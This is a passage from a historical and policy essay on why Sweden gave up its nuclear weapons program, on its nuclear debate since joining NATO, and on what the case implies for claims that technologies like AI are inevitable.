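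A secret American intention could affect Sweden's decision only if Swedes knew of it or guessed it. Jonter finds no evidence that the United States ever told the Swedish government, but he thinks Sweden's military command noticed a change in the American attitude and took it to mean that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. This made it easier for the military and the Conservatives to give up the bomb. Lundberg, writing in September 2026, goes further and states that Sweden's leaders received informal guarantees of American help against a Soviet attack. He links to a book on Sweden's secret ties with NATO.

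The two accounts differ partly over what counts as a guarantee. For *Had there been a war* (1994), Sweden's official Commission on Neutrality Policy examined archives in several countries and gathered information from more than 200 people. It found that high-ranking American officers had said on a few occasions in the late 1950s that the United States might supply Sweden with nuclear weapons in an emergency. The State Department's position was almost the opposite. A Swedish general could easily have found the officers' remarks reassuring, but they did not commit the American government.

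The Commission on Neutrality Policy also found that operational contacts with the Western powers were highly sporadic from the mid-1950s through the 1960s, and that Swedish war plans showed no sign of prepared cooperation. Military studies considered what help Sweden might get without preparation, but concluded that little could be expected early in a war. This partly conflicts with Jonter's 2020 paper, which draws on the historian Wilhelm Agrell to say that most Swedish military planning after 1960 assumed that the Americans would come. Planners can count on help that nobody has arranged, but the commission's evidence suggests that they were less confident than Jonter implies. The commission had limited access to American files, so it may have missed relevant evidence.

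According to the Arms Control Wonk post, Agrell also noted that Sweden lengthened several air force runways in the late 1960s so that they could take strategic bombers, which Sweden did not have. This suggests that Sweden expected foreign bombers, but the work came after Rapp had stopped asking for nuclear weapons. The runways may also have been meant only for emergencies, since the shortest routes for American and British bombers to important Soviet targets crossed Sweden, and damaged aircraft would have needed somewhere to land. Persbo himself cautions that few primary sources confirm close cooperation with NATO air forces in these years. The runways are better evidence that Sweden prepared for wartime cooperation than that it gave up the bomb in exchange for protection.

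The best evidence that Swedes relied on American weapons comes from Sweden's 1965 defense committee, which laid the groundwork for the defense decision of 1968. The committee recommended against acquiring nuclear weapons, but it also stated that anyone planning to attack Sweden would have to reckon with nuclear weapons being used against the attack, even though Sweden had none. The commission read this as placing Sweden under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way as its neighbors, two of which were in NATO. Some Swedish decision-makers thus believed in American protection, whether or not anyone had promised it. Any claim that Sweden simply decided to do without nuclear deterrence therefore needs serious qualification.

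### The refusal of 1966

A small budget decision is the strongest evidence that the choice was Sweden's own. After the 1965 defense proposals, FOA drew up a research plan to meet the Supreme Commander's wish for more concrete preparations, and asked for 6 million kronor. In the 1966 budget the government approved 3 million, and only for other work, such as long-term defense planning, and Parliament agreed. In Jonter's view, this ended the weapons plans in practice, because Sweden could no longer make the preparations it needed to build a bomb within a reasonable time and budget.

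The sum was so small that lack of money cannot explain the refusal, and Jonter's account mentions no American intervention in the decision. The refusal is consistent with Erlander's private turn against the bomb by 1961. By 1966, though, refusing was politically easy, because public opinion had also turned and the military was asking only for research. The decision therefore shows that the government did not want the bomb, but not how much it would have given up to avoid having one.

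### Alva Myrdal and the Geneva talks

By then Sweden had an alternative policy of disarmament to defend. In 1961 Undén asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist who had just returned from serving as ambassador to India, to develop a Swedish disarmament program. In March 1962 Sweden joined the new Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and Myrdal led its work there.

The United States also influenced this. According to Jonter's 2020 paper, the Americans wanted Sweden at the talks partly because they thought giving it a stake in disarmament would help persuade it to renounce the bomb.

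Myrdal objected to a treaty that would bind only the countries without nuclear weapons. She wanted to combine a ban on spreading the weapons with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. In 1966 she asked why an eleventh commandment against having nuclear weapons should apply only to some. That year, foreign minister Torsten Nilsson told parliament that the great powers had to limit their own arms too, since the treaty would ask countries able to make nuclear weapons to give up that option.

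This argument carried more weight coming from a country that might still build a bomb, so the government had a diplomatic reason to keep the option formally open even after it had stopped paying for the preparations. By then, some of FOA's staff were advising the delegation in Geneva.

### Signing the treaty and closing the laboratories

Sweden wanted the NPT to include a full test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. The treaty included neither, though it did require the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Sweden signed it anyway, on 19 August 1968. If the government had still wanted the bomb and had been offering to give it up in exchange for concessions, it would have had good reason to hold out for more.

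The order of events also suggests that the treaty formalized a decision Sweden had already made. At a planning conference in March 1967, FOA treated freedom of action as obsolete. In a defense bill presented on 22 May 1968, the government stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The treaty opened for signature that July.

Negotiations toward a treaty may still have influenced the earlier decision. The 1962 study group, like the Social Democratic committee before it, had made the question depend on international developments. The group favored the bomb but wrote that Sweden should destroy all its weapons plants if countries agreed on a ban. Progress in Geneva therefore weakened the case for the bomb even among people who supported it.

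The treaty also made the decision harder to reverse. The 1968 bill had left open the possibility that Sweden might reach a different conclusion if nuclear weapons became ordinary equipment for small states. When Sweden ratified the treaty on 9 January 1970, a policy that any later government could have changed became a legal obligation. In the parliamentary debate on the terms the month before, Hans Lindblad, a Liberal, proposed that Sweden leave the treaty if the nuclear powers had not clearly shown a will to disarm by its first review, five years after it took effect. Parliament rejected this motion and a similar one from the Conservatives.

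FOA began cutting back its nuclear work before the signing. The share of its research devoted to nuclear weapons fell from 26.5% in 1965/66 to 20% in 1967/68. By 1972, FOA had ended its plutonium experiments and decontaminated the laboratories at Ursvik. It eventually poured its last 7 kg of heavy water down the drain, but kept two grams of plutonium until 1986. Many of the researchers moved on to disarmament work, while FOA continued to study protection against nuclear weapons.

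Sweden did not accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's full inspection system until January 1975. The government said it had been waiting to see what terms other European countries would get. Jonter asks whether it had another reason, but does not suggest one. Sweden seems unlikely to have delayed in order to keep the option of building a bomb, since FOA had closed its plutonium laboratories three years earlier and the country had never built a reprocessing plant.

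### Rival explanations

Jonter has emphasized different factors in different publications. In his 2019 article, he lists public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military nuclear aims, and American policy, and gives Erlander much of the credit for managing the reversal. In his chapter of the conference report he edited with Rosengren, he calls the decision to make the weapons program part of the civilian one "the key factor". That decision slowed the work, which gave opponents time to organize, and made Sweden dependent on American technology.

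This explains the delay well, but the final refusal less well. By 1965 the planners had separated the two programs, at least on paper, and the government still turned down the preparations, so Jonter's broader list fits the evidence better.

Agrell's findings, as Jonter and Persbo report them, give more weight to military ties with the United States. Those ties help explain why officers who had pressed for the bomb in the 1950s accepted the decision to give it up so calmly, but they explain much less about Erlander and Undén, who had turned against it for other reasons.

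The RAND Corporation published Paul Cole's *Sweden Without the Bomb* in 1994, before Sweden declassified most of FOA's files. Jonter counts Cole among the scholars whose explanations suffer because they rely heavily on published works in English. This criticism is reasonable for the Swedish side, but it matters less for American policy, since many of the key documents are in English.

Sweden would probably have built the bomb only if several things had been different. The best opportunity was around 1957, before public opinion turned and while the military was largely united. But Sweden then had no reactor that could supply the plutonium, and Erlander would have had to risk splitting his party. By the mid-1960s, building the bomb would have required a separate military reactor, a Supreme Commander willing to put nuclear weapons ahead of new aircraft, and a prime minister who thought the bomb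 would make Sweden safer. A clear sign that the Americans would not help in a war might have changed some minds. So might the spread of nuclear weapons to other small countries, which was the only circumstance in which Sweden might reconsider under the 1968 bill.

The Arms Control Wonk post suggests that Sweden could have had a bomb in the early 1970s if it had not joined the NPT. The timetable is technically about right, but the government had refused even to prepare for building a bomb two years before it signed the treaty.

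## What the case shows about whether technologies are inevitable

In March 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, later defense minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" after becoming physically able to. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, quotes the remark in the magazine Asterisk. Healey was generalizing from four countries at most: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had tested its first device that February. But a review by the scholar Moeed Yusuf, which Robichaud cites, found that an overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 also treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. In early 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states, including Sweden, might have them by 1973.

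Of the eight countries, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by then. India and South Africa built them later, and South Africa then dismantled its weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

Healey's remark expresses a strong version of the inevitability thesis, that an actor able to build a strategically valuable technology will build it. Jonter, drawing on Meyer, describes a weaker version, in which a capable country will sooner or later try to get the bomb but may fail. In a still weaker version, capability only raises the odds. One variant holds that as a country's nuclear industry grows, the economic and psychological obstacles shrink until a bomb becomes very probable.

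The strong form of the inevitability claim looks doubtful even without Sweden. Meyer's book gives a 1982 count of 35 countries with latent capability. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, the nine that have them now and South Africa. Even if all ten were among the 35, more than two-thirds of the capable states did not build them. But many of those states may never have wanted nuclear weapons, in which case not building them showed no restraint. Sweden is a more useful case because it did want them, at least for a while.

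### The argument from Sweden

The argument has four premises:

1. Sweden was able to build a bomb.
2. It had a strong reason to want one.
3. It chose not to build one.
4. The choice has lasted.

The first premise holds if "able" means able within a few years of a decision. In 1965 Sweden was probably at least three years from a first weapon, and it had neither the plutonium nor a plant to extract it. A defender of Healey could say that Sweden was therefore never physically able to build a bomb, so its case does not test his rule. But Sweden lacked plutonium largely because nobody had ordered a military reactor and a reprocessing plant. If only states that already have the plutonium count as able, the thesis amounts to the claim that states finish bombs they have nearly finished.

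The second premise is weaker than it looks, because Sweden's reasons for wanting the bomb were strongest in the 1950s, when it could not yet build one, and had faded by the mid-1960s, when it was much closer to being able to.

Sweden also made its choice under American pressure, though not under compulsion. A defender of the strong thesis can't treat such pressure as an exception, because the thesis is that those able to build a technology will build it despite such pressure.

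Sweden is a counterexample to the claim that states capable of building nuclear weapons end up with them. The weaker claim that capable states will try to build them may still hold, since Sweden arguably did try before it stopped.

No single country can refute the weak form, because it is a claim about odds. Jonter suggested that Sweden might still count for or against it, depending on how advanced its nuclear infrastructure was. He concluded that it was advanced, which would make Sweden's abstention some evidence against the variant that ties the odds to infrastructure. But a modest infrastructure fits the evidence better, and in that case a Swedish bomb was never very probable under that variant. The Netherlands, which Jonter also lists among the abstainers, is a better test because it has a uranium enrichment plant and so meets Meyer's standard for an advanced infrastructure.

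Jonter wrote in 2001 that the thesis "cannot be tested on Sweden", because the country might still decide to build a bomb if it faced a serious enough threat. The fourth premise can never be finally confirmed, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline, but it could still prove false. Its hardest test so far began in 2024.

### Sweden's nuclear debate since 2024

Sweden still owns no nuclear weapons, but it joined NATO in 2024. According to OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, Sweden now relies on American nuclear deterrence and sits in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. In October 2025, Swedish Gripen fighters took part for the first time in exercises to escort and protect NATO's nuclear missions. Gripens also joined the alliance's nuclear exercise a year later, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sverige deltar i Steadfast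 Noon* (2026), a government press release.

In March 2025 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* asked in an editorial whether Sweden needed its own nuclear deterrent, perhaps shared with its Nordic neighbors. A week later, the defense researcher Johan Wennström quoted the editorial in a *Spectator* article, "Why Sweden needs the bomb," and answered yes. He argued that nationalist parties might come to power in France or Britain and withdraw any protection those countries had offered, and he proposed reviving Sweden's program of the 1960s.

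That autumn the *Daily Mail* and other outlets reported that some Swedish politicians wanted to restart the program. But the chief of defense, Michael Claesson, said in an interview, "There is no plan to restart that right now" (Allen 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). He added that NATO's deterrence made any further nuclear arrangement unnecessary. "Right now" leaves the future open, and the following February Claesson suggested that Europe should consider a deterrent less dependent on the United States.

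On 10 January 2026 *Dagens Nyheter* published an article with a title to the effect that nobody wanted to discuss Swedish nuclear weapons "but we must". According to OSW, the article's writers no longer trusted American policy to be predictable and thought Sweden should lead a discussion of deterrence in northern Europe. Within three weeks, Kibsgaard (2026), in *Is it Time for a Nordic Nuke?*, and Kirkegaard (2026), in *The time has sadly come for a Nordic nuclear weapon*, called for a joint Nordic weapon. Kibsgaard thinks such a project might fit within NATO, but *Nordic Nukes*, an analysis from the Washington research center CSIS, calls that reading of the alliance's rules highly contested.

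The most prominent Swedish supporter is Jimmie Åkesson, who leads the Sweden Democrats. According to a Ukrainian summary by Zhuravlov (2026), Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Åkesson had called for reviving the program and considering a Swedish weapon. His party was then the second largest in parliament.

The government has not taken up the idea, and Defense Minister Pål Jonson denies that a Nordic bomb is under consideration (Cassel, 2026). The government has looked instead to other countries' weapons. In January Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson disclosed talks with France and Britain that Breaking Defense's *Sweden weighs Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026) describes as very early, and in the spring Sweden agreed to cooperate with France on deterrence. Jonson has also said that Sweden should be able to host allied nuclear weapons in wartime. Kristersson's new cabinet,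 presented on 4 December 2026, keeps Jonson as defense minister and does not include Åkesson's party (Xinhua, *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda*, 2026).

Experts are divided at best on whether Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. In February the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences came out against it. One of its members, Lars Wedin, called the weapons politically inappropriate, militarily unnecessary and expensive, according to a summary of a *Dagens Nyheter* story on the news aggregator Ground News (2026).

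In a January 2026 poll by the firm Novus, 17% of Swedes supported developing their own nuclear weapons and 68% opposed it, almost the same as in 1965, when the figures were 17% and 69%. The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, and opinion may have shifted in between. Even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though, support was far below its 1957 level, when 40% of Swedes wanted the bomb.

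Sweden would also find a bomb harder to build than this debate sometimes implies. It has three nuclear power plants and a factory that makes reactor fuel, but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Wennström, who favors a bomb, calls this the main hurdle and hopes that France or Britain would share the technology. CSIS expects an independent production chain to take decades of investment, whereas Swedish planners in 1965 expected to need five and a half years. Sweden would also have to leave the NPT, which permits withdrawal if a state discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. The exit may still be disputed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

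So the fourth premise still holds after 58 years, with two reservations. First, Sweden has let part of its capability lapse, and abstaining is easier for a country that would need decades to build a bomb. Second, it abstains under an explicit nuclear guarantee. Calls for a Swedish bomb grew louder as that guarantee came into doubt, especially after the United States threatened in 2026 to take Greenland by force. Sweden's long abstention does not yet show whether it would go without a bomb if it had no protector.

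### Counting the abandoned programs

Writers on AI rarely discuss Sweden. Robichaud mentions it only as an early seeker of the bomb and an entry on McNamara's list. He draws his lessons for AI from nonproliferation as a whole: weak early rules can grow stronger, regulators should find the choke points, and norms matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Its four themes are the early governance of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, and none of them concerns countries that gave up a weapons program.

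*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects examples of technologies that people could have built but did not, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas also writes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Sweden appears in his work only as part of this total. If the total includes the ten states that built nuclear weapons, between 21 and 28 programs ended without producing any.

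Maas argues that people easily overlook cases of technological restraint because unbuilt weapons get less attention than new ones. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology never worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had worked. Sweden fits this description fairly well, since FOA's files stayed secret for decades and few people outside Sweden know even now how far the work went.

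However, the total includes every country that "considered" a bomb, and those whose officials only discussed one gave up less than Sweden did. Many governments also made their choice under the same American guarantees, export controls and treaty, so two dozen abandoned programs are weaker evidence than two dozen independent decisions would be.

One reader of Maas's essay objected that cost or feasibility might explain many of the examples. Maas had suggested that early electric cars lost out partly because drivers saw gasoline cars as more masculine. The reader found this deeply implausible and pointed instead to batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that culture and engineering are hard to separate, since a technology that people want attracts investment that improves it.

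Maas concedes that some actors stopped because they thought a technology wouldn't work or was too expensive. This is a good objection to the list as a whole, but it applies to Sweden only in part, because cost can't explain the government's refusal in 1966.

### How far the case carries over to AI

Earlier cases of restraint by a single actor often involved a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, or public aversion. Maas judges these features weaker or absent in AI and does not claim that restraint there will be easy. Sweden's program had all of them by the mid-1960s, so it is a poor guide to AI, which may have none.

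Money is probably the largest difference between Sweden's bomb program and AI. A bomb would have earned Sweden nothing. The profitable part of its nuclear project was electricity, which it never gave up. Sweden separated the useful technology from the dangerous one by choosing light-water reactors and building no reprocessing plant. AI so far allows no such separation, because the same model can write a company's software and find security flaws in someone else's. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even a crude bomb changes a country's standing, while AI becomes more useful with each improvement. An AI developer therefore has no single threshold at which to stop, as Sweden had.

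Control over the work also differs. FOA and AE depended on the state, and the government could halt the preparations by removing their funding from the budget. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that private firms drive AI and that their pursuit of profit may conflict with safety. A government that wanted to stop them would have to pass laws against the interests of companies with a great deal to lose. That is possible, but a much harder decision than the one Sweden made in 1966.

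The bomb also depended on a scarce material, and FOA never had more than a fraction of the plutonium needed for one weapon. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent, since chips get past export controls, rivals learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Robichaud thinks computing power could be the choke point, because developers need large, visible clusters of it. Both may be right at different stages. Training a leading model takes hardware that governments can find. But while Sweden could not copy an American bomb, anyone with a copy of a finished model can run it on far less hardware than it took to train.

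Sweden could rely, at least in part, on a friendly power that already had the weapon. A middle-sized country might likewise rely on an ally's AI systems today, but the leading developers have nobody ahead of them to rely on. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long American pause would give China the lead. Sweden's case is therefore most relevant to other middle-sized countries, while the AI decisions that worry people most belong to the United States and China.

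Most important, other countries built nuclear weapons even though Sweden did not. When Sweden signed the NPT, five had tested them and Israel had secretly built one. The case is therefore evidence about whether a particular actor must build a technology it can build, but it offers very little evidence about whether somebody will build it.

In AI, too, a developer could show real restraint and delay the technology only a little. Suppose that every American developer stopped work tomorrow and Chinese developers carried on at their present pace. If the seven-month gap that Finke reports is right, Chinese models would match today's best American ones in about seven months. A pause by a single American company would probably cause a shorter delay, because its American competitors would carry on too.

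Inga Thorsson, who opposed a Swedish bomb, thought it would encourage other countries to build their own. She never claimed that renouncing it would disarm the superpowers. An AI company that hopes its rivals will follow its example of restraint could make a similar argument. It is hard to say whether Sweden's example persuaded anyone, because the NPT and the superpowers were also pushing other states to forgo nuclear weapons.

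### What one counterexample can do

Despite these differences, Sweden is a counterexample to the strong thesis that states always build what they can. The thesis is universal, so one capable state that wanted a technology and declined to build it is enough to make it false. The counterexample does not have to resemble AI, because the thesis covers every technology.

Someone who believes technologies are inevitable can respond to the Swedish case in two ways, but both weaken the claim. The first is to insist that Sweden will build the bomb eventually, but a prediction without a date is no use to anyone deciding what to do this decade. If the prediction has a deadline, even a generous one such as fifty years, the Swedish case refutes it. The second is to defend only the weak thesis that capability makes building more likely. That is surely true, since a country without the capability can't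 build at all, but it leaves open how much more likely.

Hatz finds in a review that nuclear comparisons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for instance by widening the range of policies that people are willing to consider. The Swedish case can help in that way, but it can't establish the odds for AI. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review warn that a single historical case is a bad basis for such estimates. Someone who thinks that a particular company or state will build a dangerous AI system needs a better reason than the fact that it can. Profit and fear of a rival are better reasons, though the profit motive was much weaker in Sweden's case.
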